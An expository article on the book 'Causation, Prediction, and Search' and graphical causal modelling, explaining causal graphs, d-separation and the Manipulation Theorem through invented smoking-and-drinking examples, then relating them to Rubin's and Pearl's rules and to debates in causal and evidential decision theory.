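# Causation, Prediction, and Search: predicting the effects of new interventions from a learned causal network

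## Predicting an intervention from data gathered without it

*Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines (1993), is a book about learning cause and effect from statistical data. The authors, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, start from a few axioms that connect causal relations with probabilities. From these they derive procedures for finding causal structure in data, and conditions under which someone who has only observed a system can predict the effects of intervening on it. The field that grew around this work and that of the computer scientist Judea Pearl is called graphical causal modelling, after the diagrams of arrows that represent the causes.

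Predicting the effect of an action is difficult because the action changes the population. Suppose a government is considering a ban on smoking. Its surveys describe people who choose whether to smoke, but it wants to know the cancer rate among people forbidden to smoke. That population does not exist yet, so nobody can sample it. Spirtes and colleagues call the population that supplied the data unmanipulated and the one that the policy would produce manipulated. A randomised trial solves the problem by creating a small part of the manipulated population in advance. Where a trial would cost too much or do harm, the investigator has to infer the manipulated population's probability distribution from that of the unmanipulated population.

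Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, illustrates the difference with red wine. An insurer setting a premium wants the heart attack rate among people who drink about a glass a day, whatever their reasons. An epidemiologist considering strong incentives to drink that much wants the rate among people who would drink because of the incentives. If prosperity leads people both to drink wine and to live healthily in other ways, the rate among existing drinkers will be low, and the insurer can rely on it. An epidemiologist who uses the same rate to predict the effect of the incentives will be wrong, because the incentives will also lead people who are not prosperous to drink.

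Many statisticians held that only an experiment could answer questions like the epidemiologist's. In a 1977 textbook, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey credited the statistician George Box with having almost said that the only way to find out what happens "when a complex system is disturbed is to disturb the system". They called this caution "uncomfortably strong", then accepted it as, "if anything, too weak". Spirtes and colleagues printed the passage at the front of their book. In the chapter on prediction, they ask when, if ever, one can infer the effect of a policy from passive observation. They give Mosteller and Tukey's answer as "never" and set out to test it. That answer is easier to refute than the original caution, since one possible case of reliable prediction is enough. How often such cases occur in real data is a separate and harder question.

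### One correlation, three causal stories

The pessimists started from a sound argument, which smoking can illustrate. Suppose half the people in an invented population smoke, and 19% of smokers and 3% of non-smokers develop lung cancer, so the overall rate is 11%. How would a completely effective smoking ban change that rate?

If smoking causes the cancer, and nothing else links the two, everyone's risk becomes that of today's non-smokers and the rate falls to 3%.

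Suppose instead that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Half the people carry it, and 90% of carriers smoke, compared with 10% of the others. Whether or not they smoke, 21% of carriers and 1% of the others develop cancer. Carriers then make up 90% of smokers, whose cancer rate is 0.9 × 21% + 0.1 × 1% = 19%, and 10% of non-smokers, whose rate is 0.1 × 21% + 0.9 × 1% = 3%. The survey figures are the same as before, but the ban leaves the overall cancer rate at 11%.

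Causation might also run the other way, with some early stage of the disease driving people to smoke. If about 86% of those who develop cancer smoke, and about 46% of everyone else, the table is the same again, and a ban still leaves the cancer rate unchanged. The same data are therefore consistent with a ban lowering the rate by eight percentage points or not at all. A larger survey would not help, because all three explanations predict the same value for everything that a survey of these two variables could measure.

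Spirtes, Scheines and colleagues, in *Causal Inference*, make the same point with a population of working flashlights. Half have the switch on and the light on, and half have both off. Switch and light are interchangeable in these data, since anyone who sees that a light is off can be certain that its switch is off, and vice versa. But if someone unscrews the bulbs, the chance that a given switch is off remains one half. The joint distribution of the variables, meaning the probability of each combination of their values, is enough to work out what follows from learning that a light is off. Working out what follows from making it go off also requires knowing which variable causes which.

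Textbooks of the period went further and concluded that only experiments can establish a cause. They based this on a list of the ways a statistical relationship between X and Y can arise (X causes Y, Y causes X, each causes the other, a third variable causes both, and so on). Spirtes and colleagues ask what proof there is for this conclusion. The list shows that one cannot distinguish these explanations by measuring only X and Y, but it leaves open whether one could do so by measuring other variables as well. In *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, Scheines calls the generalization from two variables to all cases "patently fallacious", because measuring even a third variable can make a difference.

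### Graphs, independence and the assumptions that connect them

A causal graph is a diagram whose points are variables, with an arrow from A to B when A is a direct cause of B. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. Striking a match is a direct cause of its catching fire if the diagram includes only those two events, but an indirect cause if it also includes the heating of the sulphur on the tip. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and every variable reachable from it by following arrows forwards is its descendant. The graphs in the core of the theory have no cycles, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly. They may leave out causes that affect only one variable in the graph, such as asbestos in a graph about smoking and lung cancer, but they must include every common cause of any two variables in the graph.

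The causal Markov condition connects such a graph with probabilities. It holds when each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of every variable that is not its effect. In Scheines's example smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, with no other connection between them. Among people with the same smoking habits, then, the colour of someone's fingers carries no information about cancer. An equivalent statement is that the joint distribution splits into one factor for each variable, conditional on its parents:

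P(smoking, fingers, cancer) = P(smoking) × P(fingers | smoking) × P(cancer | smoking)

The condition directly yields a short list of independencies, and others follow from those in ways that are hard to see. Pearl's test for finding them all is d-separation. It looks at every path between two variables, where a path may run along arrows in either direction, and checks whether something blocks it. A path can pass through a variable in three ways:

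- In a chain, such as exposure to chickenpox → infection → rash, the path is open. Holding the middle variable fixed blocks it: once a child has the infection, where she caught it makes no difference to the rash.
- With a common cause, as in yellow fingers ← smoking → lung cancer, the path is also open, and holding smoking fixed blocks it.
- At a collider, where two arrows meet, the path starts out blocked. Take charged battery → car starts ← fuel in the tank. The state of the battery is no guide to the state of the tank. But if the car will not start and the battery turns out to be fine, an empty tank becomes more likely. Holding the collider fixed has opened the path.

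Learning about an effect of the collider also opens the path. If we learn that the driver took the bus, we have some evidence that the car failed, which links battery and fuel in the same way. By definition, two variables are d-separated given a set of variables Z when every path between them contains either a non-collider in Z or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z.

To apply the rule to a slightly larger graph, suppose two paths join X and Y, X → U ← Y and X ← W ← Z → V ← Y. Without conditioning, X and Y are independent because the colliders U and V block both paths. Conditioning on U opens the first path, so X and Y may become dependent. If we instead condition on V and Z, X and Y are independent. Conditioning on V opens the collider there, but conditioning on Z, a common cause of W and V, blocks the same path, and U still blocks the other.

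A third variable can help determine the direction of an arrow. In the chain X → Y → Z, X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y, whereas in the collider X → Y ← Z, they are independent but become dependent given Y. Data on all three variables can therefore distinguish the chain from the collider, although data on any one pair could not give the direction of its arrow.

Inferring a graph from data requires a further assumption, called faithfulness. It holds when the graph entails, through the Markov condition, every independence in the population, so that none arises because two effects happen to cancel. The Markov condition rules out graphs that entail an independence missing from the data. Faithfulness also rules out graphs that fail to entail an independence present in the data.

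Finally, a set of measured variables is causally sufficient when it includes every common cause of any two of its members. Scheines gives the example of four test scores that all depend on intelligence. A graph that includes intelligence can satisfy the Markov condition, but the four scores alone are not causally sufficient, because their common cause is missing from the data.

### The three prediction problems

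In this theory, an intervention, or manipulation, changes how certain chosen variables get their values and leaves the system's other mechanisms unchanged. Spirtes and colleagues assume that the investigator knows which variables will be manipulated and what the intervention will do to them, for example, that a ban will set the probability of smoking to zero. They also assume that the intervention may remove direct causes of the manipulated variables but adds no new ones from within the system. None of this knowledge comes from the data. The book distinguishes three problems by how much the investigator knows about the graph.

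In the easiest case, the investigator knows the whole causal graph. The investigator can then calculate the result of the manipulation from the graph and the unmanipulated distribution, using a formula that Spirtes and colleagues call the Manipulation Theorem. They place the work of the statistician Donald Rubin, Paul Holland, John Pratt and Robert Schlaifer here. These four had given rules for when a probability observed in one population carries over to another in which everybody receives the same treatment, and the rules presuppose this kind of causal knowledge.

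More often the graph is unknown. If the investigator has measured all the common causes, a search procedure can use the independencies in the data to find a class of graphs that fit the data equally well. The investigator then works out the effect of the manipulation in each graph. If every graph gives the same result, that result is the prediction; otherwise there is no prediction.

Spirtes and colleagues call the problem "difficult, interesting and realistic" when the graph is unknown and there may also be unmeasured common causes. For example, an unmeasured gene might influence both smoking and lung cancer. They think most observational studies would look like this to anyone without unsupported preconceptions, and they suppose that Mosteller and Tukey had such studies in mind. Any rebuttal that matters therefore has to succeed in this case. The class of candidate graphs is far larger than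 when hidden variables are ruled out, because it includes graphs with any number of them.

An effect is predictable, or identifiable, when it has the same value in every causal model compatible with what the investigator knows. A prediction method can therefore correctly return "not possible", and Spirtes includes this output in his definition of the task. He also notes that causal predictions are harder to check than ordinary statistical forecasts, which can be tested against data set aside for that purpose. Causal predictions concern a manipulated population that may never exist, and another sample from the unmanipulated population cannot in general confirm them.

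### Why one network serves for interventions nobody had in mind

A causal graph can predict the effects of interventions that its maker never considered, whereas a regression equation fitted to answer one question is usually of little use for another. For example, suppose a graph shows that smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. It implies that bleaching people's fingers will change neither smoking nor cancer. Curing the cancer, if that could be done without affecting anything else, will change neither smoking nor finger color. Getting people to stop smoking can change both finger color and cancer.

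Each factor of the joint distribution describes how one variable depends on its direct causes, separately from the rest, so an intervention on smoking replaces only the factor for smoking. The intervention can be a ban, a tax or a lottery, as long as we can specify its effect on smoking and it affects the rest of the system only through smoking. For this reason, Spirtes defines a causal model as one that specifies a distribution for each possible manipulation, including doing nothing.

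If each of ten yes-or-no variables can be left alone, forced to "yes" or forced to "no", there are 3^10, or 59,049, different courses of action. No research programme will try them all, but if no variable has more than two parents, a graph and at most forty probabilities are enough to predict the outcome of every one. In studies of gene activity, where Spirtes puts the number of variables in the tens of thousands, even one experiment per variable is often impractical.

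These predictions depend on having the right graph, which the independencies may not identify. Scheines compares the smoking graph with a deliberately absurd rival, yellow fingers → smoking → lung cancer. Both entail the same single independence, between fingers and cancer given smoking. Both also imply that manipulating smoking can change the cancer rate and that manipulating cancer changes nothing else. But in the rival graph, staining people's fingers would alter how much they smoke. Because the graphs differ about the fingers, an investigator who could not choose between them could make only the predictions they share.

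### How the theory came about

Most of the ideas are older than the book. In the first half of the twentieth century, the geneticist Sewall Wright drew causal diagrams with arrows and used them to work out what correlations a set of linear causal relations would produce. Trygve Haavelmo argued in 1944 that some equations in an economic model are more "autonomous" than others, meaning that they would continue to hold when other parts of the economy changed. Herbert Simon proposed a way to read a causal order off a system of equations in 1953, and a year later he worked out, for particular cases, which correlations should vanish under which causal arrangement. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold represented an intervention by replacing the equation for the manipulated variable with a constant. In *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues trace the theory of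 interventions back to that step.

Spirtes and colleagues judged that these writers lacked a general principle connecting graphs with probabilities. Harri Kiiveri and Terry Speed supplied one in 1982 with their versions of the Markov condition. Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) added d-separation and the definition of faithfulness. Pearl had developed the networks as an efficient way for an artificial agent to store its uncertainty about the world, and at first rejected a causal reading of them. He doubted that any search could be reliable when unobserved common causes might explain the associations in the data, the same worry that made the third prediction problem look hopeless.

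Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines began their work at the University of Pittsburgh about ten years before the book, starting with linear models from psychology and the social sciences. They presented the 1993 book as a return to the programme of G. Udny Yule, an early statistician who investigated when one can infer causes from samples. In their account, Ronald Fisher's sharp division between experimental and non-experimental inquiry had largely displaced that programme. They claimed little novelty for the axioms and credited versions of them to statisticians and to Pearl. They described the Manipulation Theorem as a rule that people had used tacitly "innumerable times" but that, as far as they knew, no one had written down in general form. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (2000) is the second edition, published by MIT Press, which added a new introduction and a long survey of developments in the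 field since the first.

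## Calculating the effect of a new intervention from a known causal graph

An investigator who already knows the causal graph can use the Manipulation Theorem to calculate the effect of a new intervention. Spirtes and colleagues introduce the theorem with the example of a Surgeon General who wants to know how much cancer there would be if nobody in the United States were allowed to smoke. In their example, drinking complicates the answer because it influences whether people smoke and also directly affects their risk of cancer.

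### Policy variables and the three graphs

*Causation, Prediction, and Search* represents a smoking ban by adding a variable, Ban Smoking, with an arrow from it to smoking. Ban Smoking is off in the population that supplied the data and on in the hypothetical population under the ban. A variable whose change of value represents an intervention is called a policy variable. Arrows may run from a policy variable into the system, but not the other way.

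The diagram that includes the policy variable is the combined graph. Here it has four arrows:

- Ban Smoking → Smoking
- Drinking → Smoking
- Drinking → Cancer
- Smoking → Cancer

Removing Ban Smoking and its arrow gives the unmanipulated graph, which describes the current causal relationships. The manipulated graph describes the same three variables under the policy. It can differ from the unmanipulated graph only by lacking some arrows into the variables the policy acts on. A completely effective ban removes the arrow from drinking to smoking, because drinkers then smoke no more than anyone else.

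One combined graph has to cover both populations, which excludes interventions that reverse a causal relation. When a driver presses the accelerator, the engine turns the wheels, but when the car rolls downhill, the wheels can turn the engine. An acyclic graph cannot contain both arrows, so the theorem does not apply to an intervention that switches the car from one condition to the other. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* gives no way to tell from non-experimental data whether a mechanism is reversible, so the investigator has to know this already.

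Decision analysts use a similar device, the influence diagram, in which some points stand for choices and others for uncertain quantities. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, go further and define causes in terms of the available choices. Roughly, C causes Y if the choices can change Y, but not once the value of C is settled. On this definition, a person's genotype becomes a cause of lung cancer only when someone can choose to alter it, for instance by gene therapy. The graphs of Spirtes and colleagues include an arrow from a gene to the cancer it causes whether or not anyone can change the gene. That suits their purpose better, because the same graph can still be used when a new kind of intervention becomes possible.

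### The Manipulation Theorem

Write D for drinking, S for smoking and C for cancer. By the causal Markov condition, the joint distribution in the unmanipulated population is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(D, S, C) = P(D) × P(S | D) × P(C | D, S)

In the combined graph, the policy variable Ban is an extra parent of smoking, so the factor for smoking becomes P(S | D, Ban). The other two factors don't change, because Ban is not a parent of drinking or cancer. Setting Ban to "off" gives today's distribution, and setting it to "on" gives the distribution under the ban, which differs only in the factor for smoking.

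The Manipulation Theorem generalises this to any graph without cycles and any number of manipulated variables:

P_Man(all variables) = [product of P_Man(X | parents of X) over the manipulated variables] × [product of P_Unman(X | parents of X) over the rest]

P_Unman and P_Man are the probabilities before and after the intervention. For the manipulated variables, "parents" means parents in the manipulated graph, and for the rest it means parents in the unmanipulated graph. The investigator supplies the factors for the manipulated variables from knowledge of the policy and estimates the other factors from the data. To predict a single variable, such as cancer, the investigator adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of values in which it occurs.

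Spirtes and colleagues think the theorem needs no separate justification because it follows from the Markov condition. The risk is in assuming that the condition holds for the combined graph, including the policy variable, so that the ban does not change the other factors. The equation also applies only where the data define the conditional probabilities. If every drinker in the survey smoked, the survey would contain no cancer rate for drinkers who do not smoke, and a ban would put every drinker in that category.

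### A smoking ban in numbers

The following figures are invented.

| | Share of population | Smoke today | Cancer rate if they do not smoke | Cancer rate if they smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkers | 40% | 60% | 3% | 15% |
| Non-drinkers | 60% | 20% | 1% | 10% |

People who both drink and smoke make up 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of this population. Another 16% only drink, 12% only smoke and 48% do neither. The cancer rate today is therefore

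0.24 × 15% + 0.16 × 3% + 0.12 × 10% + 0.48 × 1% = 5.76%

Among the 64% who do not smoke, the rate is 1.5%. It is tempting to predict that a ban would bring everyone's rate down to that figure. The theorem gives a different answer. It replaces the smoking factor with one that puts the probability of smoking at zero for drinkers and non-drinkers alike, and keeps the shares of drinkers and non-drinkers and all the cancer rates:

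0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8%

The gap arises because only 25% of today's non-smokers drink, whereas under the ban everyone would be a non-smoker and 40% would drink. A forecaster who used the survey's figure for non-smokers would credit the ban with some of the benefit of not drinking.

Now suppose that the government drops the ban and proposes a cigarette tax, which it expects to halve smoking at each level of drinking. Smoking falls to 30% among drinkers and 10% among the others. Putting those two numbers in place of the old ones gives

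0.12 × 15% + 0.28 × 3% + 0.06 × 10% + 0.54 × 1% = 3.78%

Here the investigator has to know more about the policy than its effect on the total number of smokers. If the tax cut the overall smoking rate from 36% to 18%, but the whole reduction came from drinkers, the cancer rate would fall to 3.6%. The theorem requires the new probability of smoking given its parents, which cannot be obtained from the survey.

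The same network can be used to predict what would happen if everyone stopped drinking. This intervention replaces P(D) and keeps the original smoking factor. The smoking rate becomes 20%, the rate among non-drinkers, so the cancer rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. The prediction includes both the direct benefit of not drinking and the indirect benefit of less smoking. None of these three calculations required new data or any change to the rest of the network.

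### Hard and soft interventions

Under the ban, knowing whether someone drinks no longer helps predict whether she smokes. It still helps under the tax, because drinkers continue to smoke three times as often as other people, so the manipulated graph for the tax keeps the arrow from drinking to smoking. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call an intervention "structural", or hard, if it cuts a variable off from its causes and alone determines the variable's probabilities. They call it "parametric", or soft, if it changes the probabilities but the causes keep their influence. They regard the two as opposite ends of a continuum.

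A medical trial that assigns the drug by coin flip is a hard intervention. Assigning people incomes at random would be one too, but it would cost an enormous amount, and it would be unethical to leave some people with less than they need to live on. An experimenter might instead add $10,000 a year to each person's earnings. This would be a soft intervention, because income would still depend on education and family background. Biologists can use both kinds. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives the perfect knockout of a gene as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as a soft one. Sometimes only a soft intervention is possible, even in principle. Eberhardt and Scheines cite the philosopher John Campbell's argument that nobody can make a person's belief independent of her earlier beliefs and experiences, or that if somebody did, it would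 be doubtful whether she was still the same person.

Soft interventions leave confounding in place. If a coin flip determined who smoked in the invented population, 12% of smokers and 1.8% of non-smokers would develop cancer, and smoking would account for the whole difference. After the tax, the figures are 13.3% and about 1.7%. Comparing smokers with non-smokers after the tax would therefore overstate the harm of smoking, because the smokers still include a disproportionate number of drinkers. The Manipulation Theorem applies to both interventions, provided that the investigator knows the graph and the new factor.

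*Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) still uses this vocabulary. In that paper, a hard manipulation deletes the arrows into its target, while a soft one adds a new input variable. "Policy variables" is one of the names for such inputs.

### Manipulating several variables at once

To predict the effect of a combined policy, the investigator replaces one factor for each manipulated variable. If the government imposes the tax and drinking also ends, the smoking rate becomes 10%, the rate for non-drinkers under the tax, and the cancer rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%. Adding the effects of the separate policies would give the wrong rate. The tax alone lowers the cancer rate by 1.98 percentage points and ending drinking alone lowers it by 2.96, which together would leave 0.82%, less than the 1% rate among people who neither drink nor smoke.

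The investigator must also know whether the interventions are independent of each other. Suppose the state decides by lottery who smokes and who drinks, half the population in each case, and everyone complies. With two separate lotteries, each of the four combinations contains a quarter of the people, and the cancer rate is 7.25%. If one lottery decides both, half the people do both and half do neither, and the rate is 8%, even though the proportions of smokers and drinkers are the same. To predict the effect of a policy, the investigator therefore needs the joint distribution that it will impose on the manipulated variables. Eberhardt and Scheines assume independent interventions when they prove their results, and note that "fat-hand" interventions, which act on two variables in a correlated way, need different treatment.

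### Which observed probabilities stay the same

In the smoking-ban example, the survey's cancer rate for non-smokers poorly predicted the effect of the ban, but its separate rates for non-smokers who drink and non-smokers who do not were reliable. Spirtes and colleagues call a conditional probability P(Y | Z) invariant under a manipulation if it has the same value whether the policy variable is on or off. They ask how to tell in advance which conditional probabilities are invariant.

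One way to predict the effect is to apply d-separation to the combined graph, which includes the policy variable. If Z d-separates the policy variable from Y, then P(Y | Z) is invariant. Ban Smoking and cancer are not d-separated given smoking, because smoking is a collider on the path Ban Smoking → Smoking ← Drinking → Cancer, and conditioning on it opens the path. Non-smokers are more likely to be drinkers under a ban than without one, because without the ban many drinkers would smoke. Conditioning on drinking as well blocks the path, so the cancer rate given both smoking and drinking is the same with or without the ban.

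Theorem 7.1 gives a test that uses the unmanipulated graph alone, so nobody has to draw the policy variable. It relies on the idea of an informative variable. A variable is informative about Y given Z if it meets two conditions: Z does not d-separate it from Y, and it is a direct or indirect cause of Y or of something in Z. (Y itself and the members of Z do not count.) When the manipulation acts on a variable X other than Y, the theorem guarantees that P(Y | Z) is invariant in these circumstances:

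- X is in Z, and none of its parents is Y or an informative variable.
- X is not in Z, and X is not itself an informative variable.

The reason for the rule is clear if one imagines the policy variable as a new parent of X. When X is in Z, conditioning on it opens a path between the policy variable and X's other parents, which connects the policy variable to Y if any of those parents leads to Y. When X is not in Z, the policy variable can be connected to Y only through X. If X also has no effects in Y or Z, any connection between X and Y comes through X's own causes. The path from the policy variable is then blocked at X, because X is a collider on that path and neither X nor any of its effects is in Z.

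In the example, drinking is a parent of smoking and is informative about cancer given smoking, so the theorem does not guarantee that P(C | S) is invariant when smoking is manipulated. P(C | S, D) is invariant because smoking's only parent is in the conditioning set. P(D) is also invariant, since smoking does not cause drinking. The 1.8% calculation used only P(C | S, D) and P(D).

A corollary for the simplest case is that P(Y | X) is invariant under a manipulation of X if Y is not a cause of X and the two have no common cause. Drinking and cancer meet both conditions in the example, so the predicted cancer rate after an end to drinking should equal the rate among today's non-drinkers. Their rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, which matches the prediction.

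### The rules of Rubin and of Pratt and Schlaifer

Rubin, and later Pratt and Schlaifer, had approached the same question without graphs. Rubin begins with dispositions. A glass vase is fragile even if nobody strikes it, and in the same way each child is disposed to get a certain score after a reading programme, even one she never takes. Each possible treatment x therefore has a variable whose value for each individual is the outcome she would have if someone forced x on her. Investigators can observe this value only for people who received x.

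Pratt and Schlaifer give a rule for when the outcomes observed among people who received x match those that would follow from forcing x on everyone. As Spirtes and colleagues paraphrase it, it is sufficient and "almost necessary" that the treatment people actually receive be independent of the outcomes they would have under each forced treatment. The condition is only "almost" necessary because the probabilities can happen to match without it.

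Spirtes and colleagues illustrate the rule with small tables. In one, an unmeasured variable V is 0 or 1 with equal probability and determines X, which always has the same value as V. The outcome is Y = X + V + U, where U is unrelated to the others and equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Among units observed with X = 1, V is also 1, and Y averages 3.5. Forcing X = 1 on every unit leaves V at 0 for half of them, so Y averages only 3. Applying the rule reveals the problem, because under forced treatment Y would average 2.5 for units whose actual X is 0 and 3.5 for the others, so the forced outcome depends on the actual X. The corollary to Theorem 7.1 leads to the same conclusion because V is a common cause of X and Y.

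When the simple comparison fails, measuring more variables may help, as measuring drinking did. Pratt and Schlaifer have a second rule for these cases, which Spirtes and colleagues also derive from Theorem 7.1. They illustrate the point with an example from Rubin, in which a school assigns children to one of two reading programmes based on their pre-test scores. Unmeasured factors affect both the pre-test and the post-test. To estimate the average post-test score if all the children took the first programme, Rubin finds the average for its participants at each pre-test score, then weights each average by the proportion of children across both programmes who had that pre-test score.

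This is the smoking-ban calculation with pre-test scores in place of drinking. Forcing a programme on everyone removes the arrow from pre-test to programme. It doesn't change the distribution of pre-test scores or the distribution of post-test scores given pre-test and programme. The unmeasured factors don't invalidate the calculation, because they influence the choice of programme only through the pre-test score. Spirtes and colleagues read Rubin as tacitly assuming that the manipulated population has this altered graph.

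Rubin's rules and the graphical ones agree in these cases, but they require different kinds of judgement. To use Rubin's, the investigator must judge whether the treatment children received is independent of the scores they would have had under a treatment they did not receive, which is hard to do directly. Most people will find it easier to judge whether anything influenced both the treatment and the score, as the graphical rules require.

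### Pearl's do-operator

Pearl developed an equivalent account at about the same time, and most people now use his notation. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, represents each variable as a function of its parents and a random disturbance. The simplest intervention fixes the value of one variable. To represent it, one deletes the equation for that variable and substitutes the value wherever the variable appears in the other equations. Pearl wrote this as set(X = x), which later became do(X = x). To fix several variables, one deletes the equation for each and substitutes their values in the same way.

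In terms of probabilities, the do-operator removes a factor from the product. For the smoking ban,

P(D, C | do(no smoking)) = P(D) × P(C | D, no smoking)

Pearl notes that this formula also follows from the Manipulation Theorem or from the G-computation formula that the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986. He adds, citing Spirtes and colleagues, that the statistician Stephen Fienberg independently conjectured it in a 1991 seminar. The basic do-operator covers hard interventions, which set a variable to one value. The Manipulation Theorem lets the investigator replace the old factor with any probabilities, so the same formula also covers the cigarette tax. The difference is mostly notational, because Pearl's equations also allow an intervention to change a function without replacing it with a constant.

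Knowing the graph is not always enough to complete the calculation. If the survey had not asked about drinking, the investigator could not have computed the 1.8%. Pearl points out that the calculation always goes through when the data include every parent of the manipulated variables, and his back-door criterion shows which other sets of measured variables will do. A set Z qualifies for predicting the effect of X on Y if it contains no effects of X and blocks every path between them that begins with an arrow into X. The prediction is then an average over the values of Z, weighted by how common they are in the whole population:

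P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Pearl describes Theorem 7.1 as equivalent to the back-door criterion but more complicated. The formula is valid if both P(y | x, z) and P(z) are invariant. Blocking the back-door paths ensures that P(y | x, z) is invariant, and keeping effects of X out of Z ensures that P(z) is too. Where no set of measured variables meets the criterion, Pearl's do-calculus can sometimes provide another way to calculate the effect.

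### Intervening as conditioning

The book defines the probability of cancer under a ban as P(C | Ban = on). This is an ordinary conditional probability, like the 1.5% rate among people who do not smoke, but it conditions on a policy rather than on the behaviour that the policy would bring about. It is hard to find because the survey contains nobody for whom Ban is on. The theorem solves this problem by rewriting P(C | Ban = on) in terms of probabilities that are the same whether Ban is on or off.

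Treating a policy as a variable raises the awkward question of how likely the government is to adopt it. The statistician Philip Dawid avoids this question by using a regime indicator that has no probability distribution. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the indicator has one value for each treatment that somebody might impose and an "idle" value for when people are left alone. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) identifies these indicators with the policy variables of Spirtes and colleagues. As *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) explains, the rules of conditional independence still apply to them essentially as if they were random. Dawid insists that any link between the idle regime and the others is an assumption that the investigator must state and defend.

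In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber reaches a similar conclusion without a policy variable. Someone who learns that a person has been made to stop smoking learns more than that the person does not smoke, and should condition on everything she has learned. For Huber, this means conditioning on not smoking together with each possible state of smoking's causes, then averaging the results using the original probabilities of those states. In the example, the weights are 40% for drinkers and 60% for non-drinkers, which again gives 1.8%. Conditioning on not smoking alone would have changed the weights to 25% and 75%.

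### Causal and evidential decision theory

The distinction between conditioning on an act and conditioning on an intervention is relevant to an old dispute about rational choice. Evidential decision theorists advise people to choose the option for which good outcomes are most probable, given that they choose it. Causal decision theorists hold that only an act's effects should count.

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about cases like the invented population in which a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. In that population, 19% of smokers and 3% of non-smokers develop lung cancer, although smoking does no harm. Someone who would enjoy smoking but dreads cancer has an evidential reason to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she carries the gene. A causal decision theorist would tell her to smoke. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. An opaque box contains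 $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains the $1,000,000. But its contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more either way.

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek used the framework of Spirtes and colleagues to argue that much of this debate is misplaced. In their view, both sides can calculate expected value with ordinary conditional probabilities, but they disagree over whether to condition on an event, such as smoking, or on an action to bring that event about. An intervention to smoke works like a policy variable that the gene does not cause, so by the Markov condition it carries no information about the gene. In the example, the chance of cancer is 11%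 given an intervention either to smoke or to abstain, so by the evidential theorist's own formula, the person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Two people can agree on what makes a choice rational but disagree about whether she should expect her choice to be an intervention, which is a question about the causal facts. Hitchcock later extended the proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, and Huber concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a form of evidential decision theory.

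The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, replies that people may be unable to intervene in the required sense. Suppose that an agent's character fully determines her choice in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor errs only because its evidence about her character is imperfect. Then nothing independent of her character affects the choice, so there is no intervention to condition on. The agent still has to decide what to do, as a robot would. If random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes changed which box she took, they would count as interventions in the technical sense, but they would not help because she does not control them.

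Schwarz also develops an objection of Reuben Stern's that applies even when interventions are available. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two causal hypotheses. On one, her intervention and a good outcome each have a probability of 0.9; on the other, each has a probability of 0.1. Under both hypotheses, the intervention and the outcome are independent. Before acting, she gives the good outcome a probability of 0.5. Intervening is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability to 0.9, so the probability of the good outcome becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she follows the formula, she will intervene to obtain an outcome that her intervention does nothing to cause.

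Stern's *The Chances of Choices* shows that foreknowledge causes a different problem. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause low birth weight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous to the child. Birth weight is a collider, so learning its value makes her decision to smoke and the baby's genes dependent. Smoking would now be good news, because it would help explain the low weight and so make the genetic condition less likely. Conditioning on the intervention therefore recommends smoking, which causal decision theory rejects because smoking would not change the baby's genes.

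The trouble with uncertain hypotheses has at least two possible remedies. Stern earlier proposed calculating the expected value within each causal hypothesis, then averaging the results using the agent's credences before acting. In Schwarz's example, this leaves the probability of the good outcome at 0.5. Schwarz accepts the repair but argues that it makes interventions redundant, since the older causal decision theories of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms already averaged over hypotheses in this way. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to save Glymour and Meek's idea by counting a choice as genuine only if each option has the same objective chance immediately before the agent decides. The agent's intervention would then be equally probable on both hypotheses, so it could not be evidence for either. Stern leaves open whether real choices meet this condition.

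This objection does not apply to the Manipulation Theorem, which takes the graph and the probabilities as known. But a government that is unsure which of several causal models is correct faces a version of the agent's problem if it treats its decision to adopt a policy as evidence about which model is true. To predict what the policy will cause, it should calculate the effect in each model separately and leave the models' probabilities as they were before the decision.

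## Why the rest of the system is assumed to behave as before

The 1.8% forecast for the smoking ban used the survey's figures for the share of drinkers and for the cancer rates given smoking and drinking, and assumed that the ban would change neither. That assumption rests on the causal Markov condition, so anyone who relies on the forecast needs a reason to believe the condition. Spirtes and colleagues defend it with a mathematical result about deterministic systems and an appeal to experience. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, a persistent critic, argues that the condition fails when causes act by chance.

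### From the Markov condition to unchanged factors

In the combined graph, the ban's only arrow runs to smoking. By the Markov condition, drinking is therefore independent of the ban, and cancer is independent of the ban given smoking and drinking. This reasoning depends on the combined graph being correct. If people drink more to console themselves for the loss of cigarettes, the graph is missing an arrow from the ban to drinking. The graph is also wrong if something outside it influences both the ban and the other variables. For example, a government might ban smoking because of growing concern about health that is also reducing drinking.

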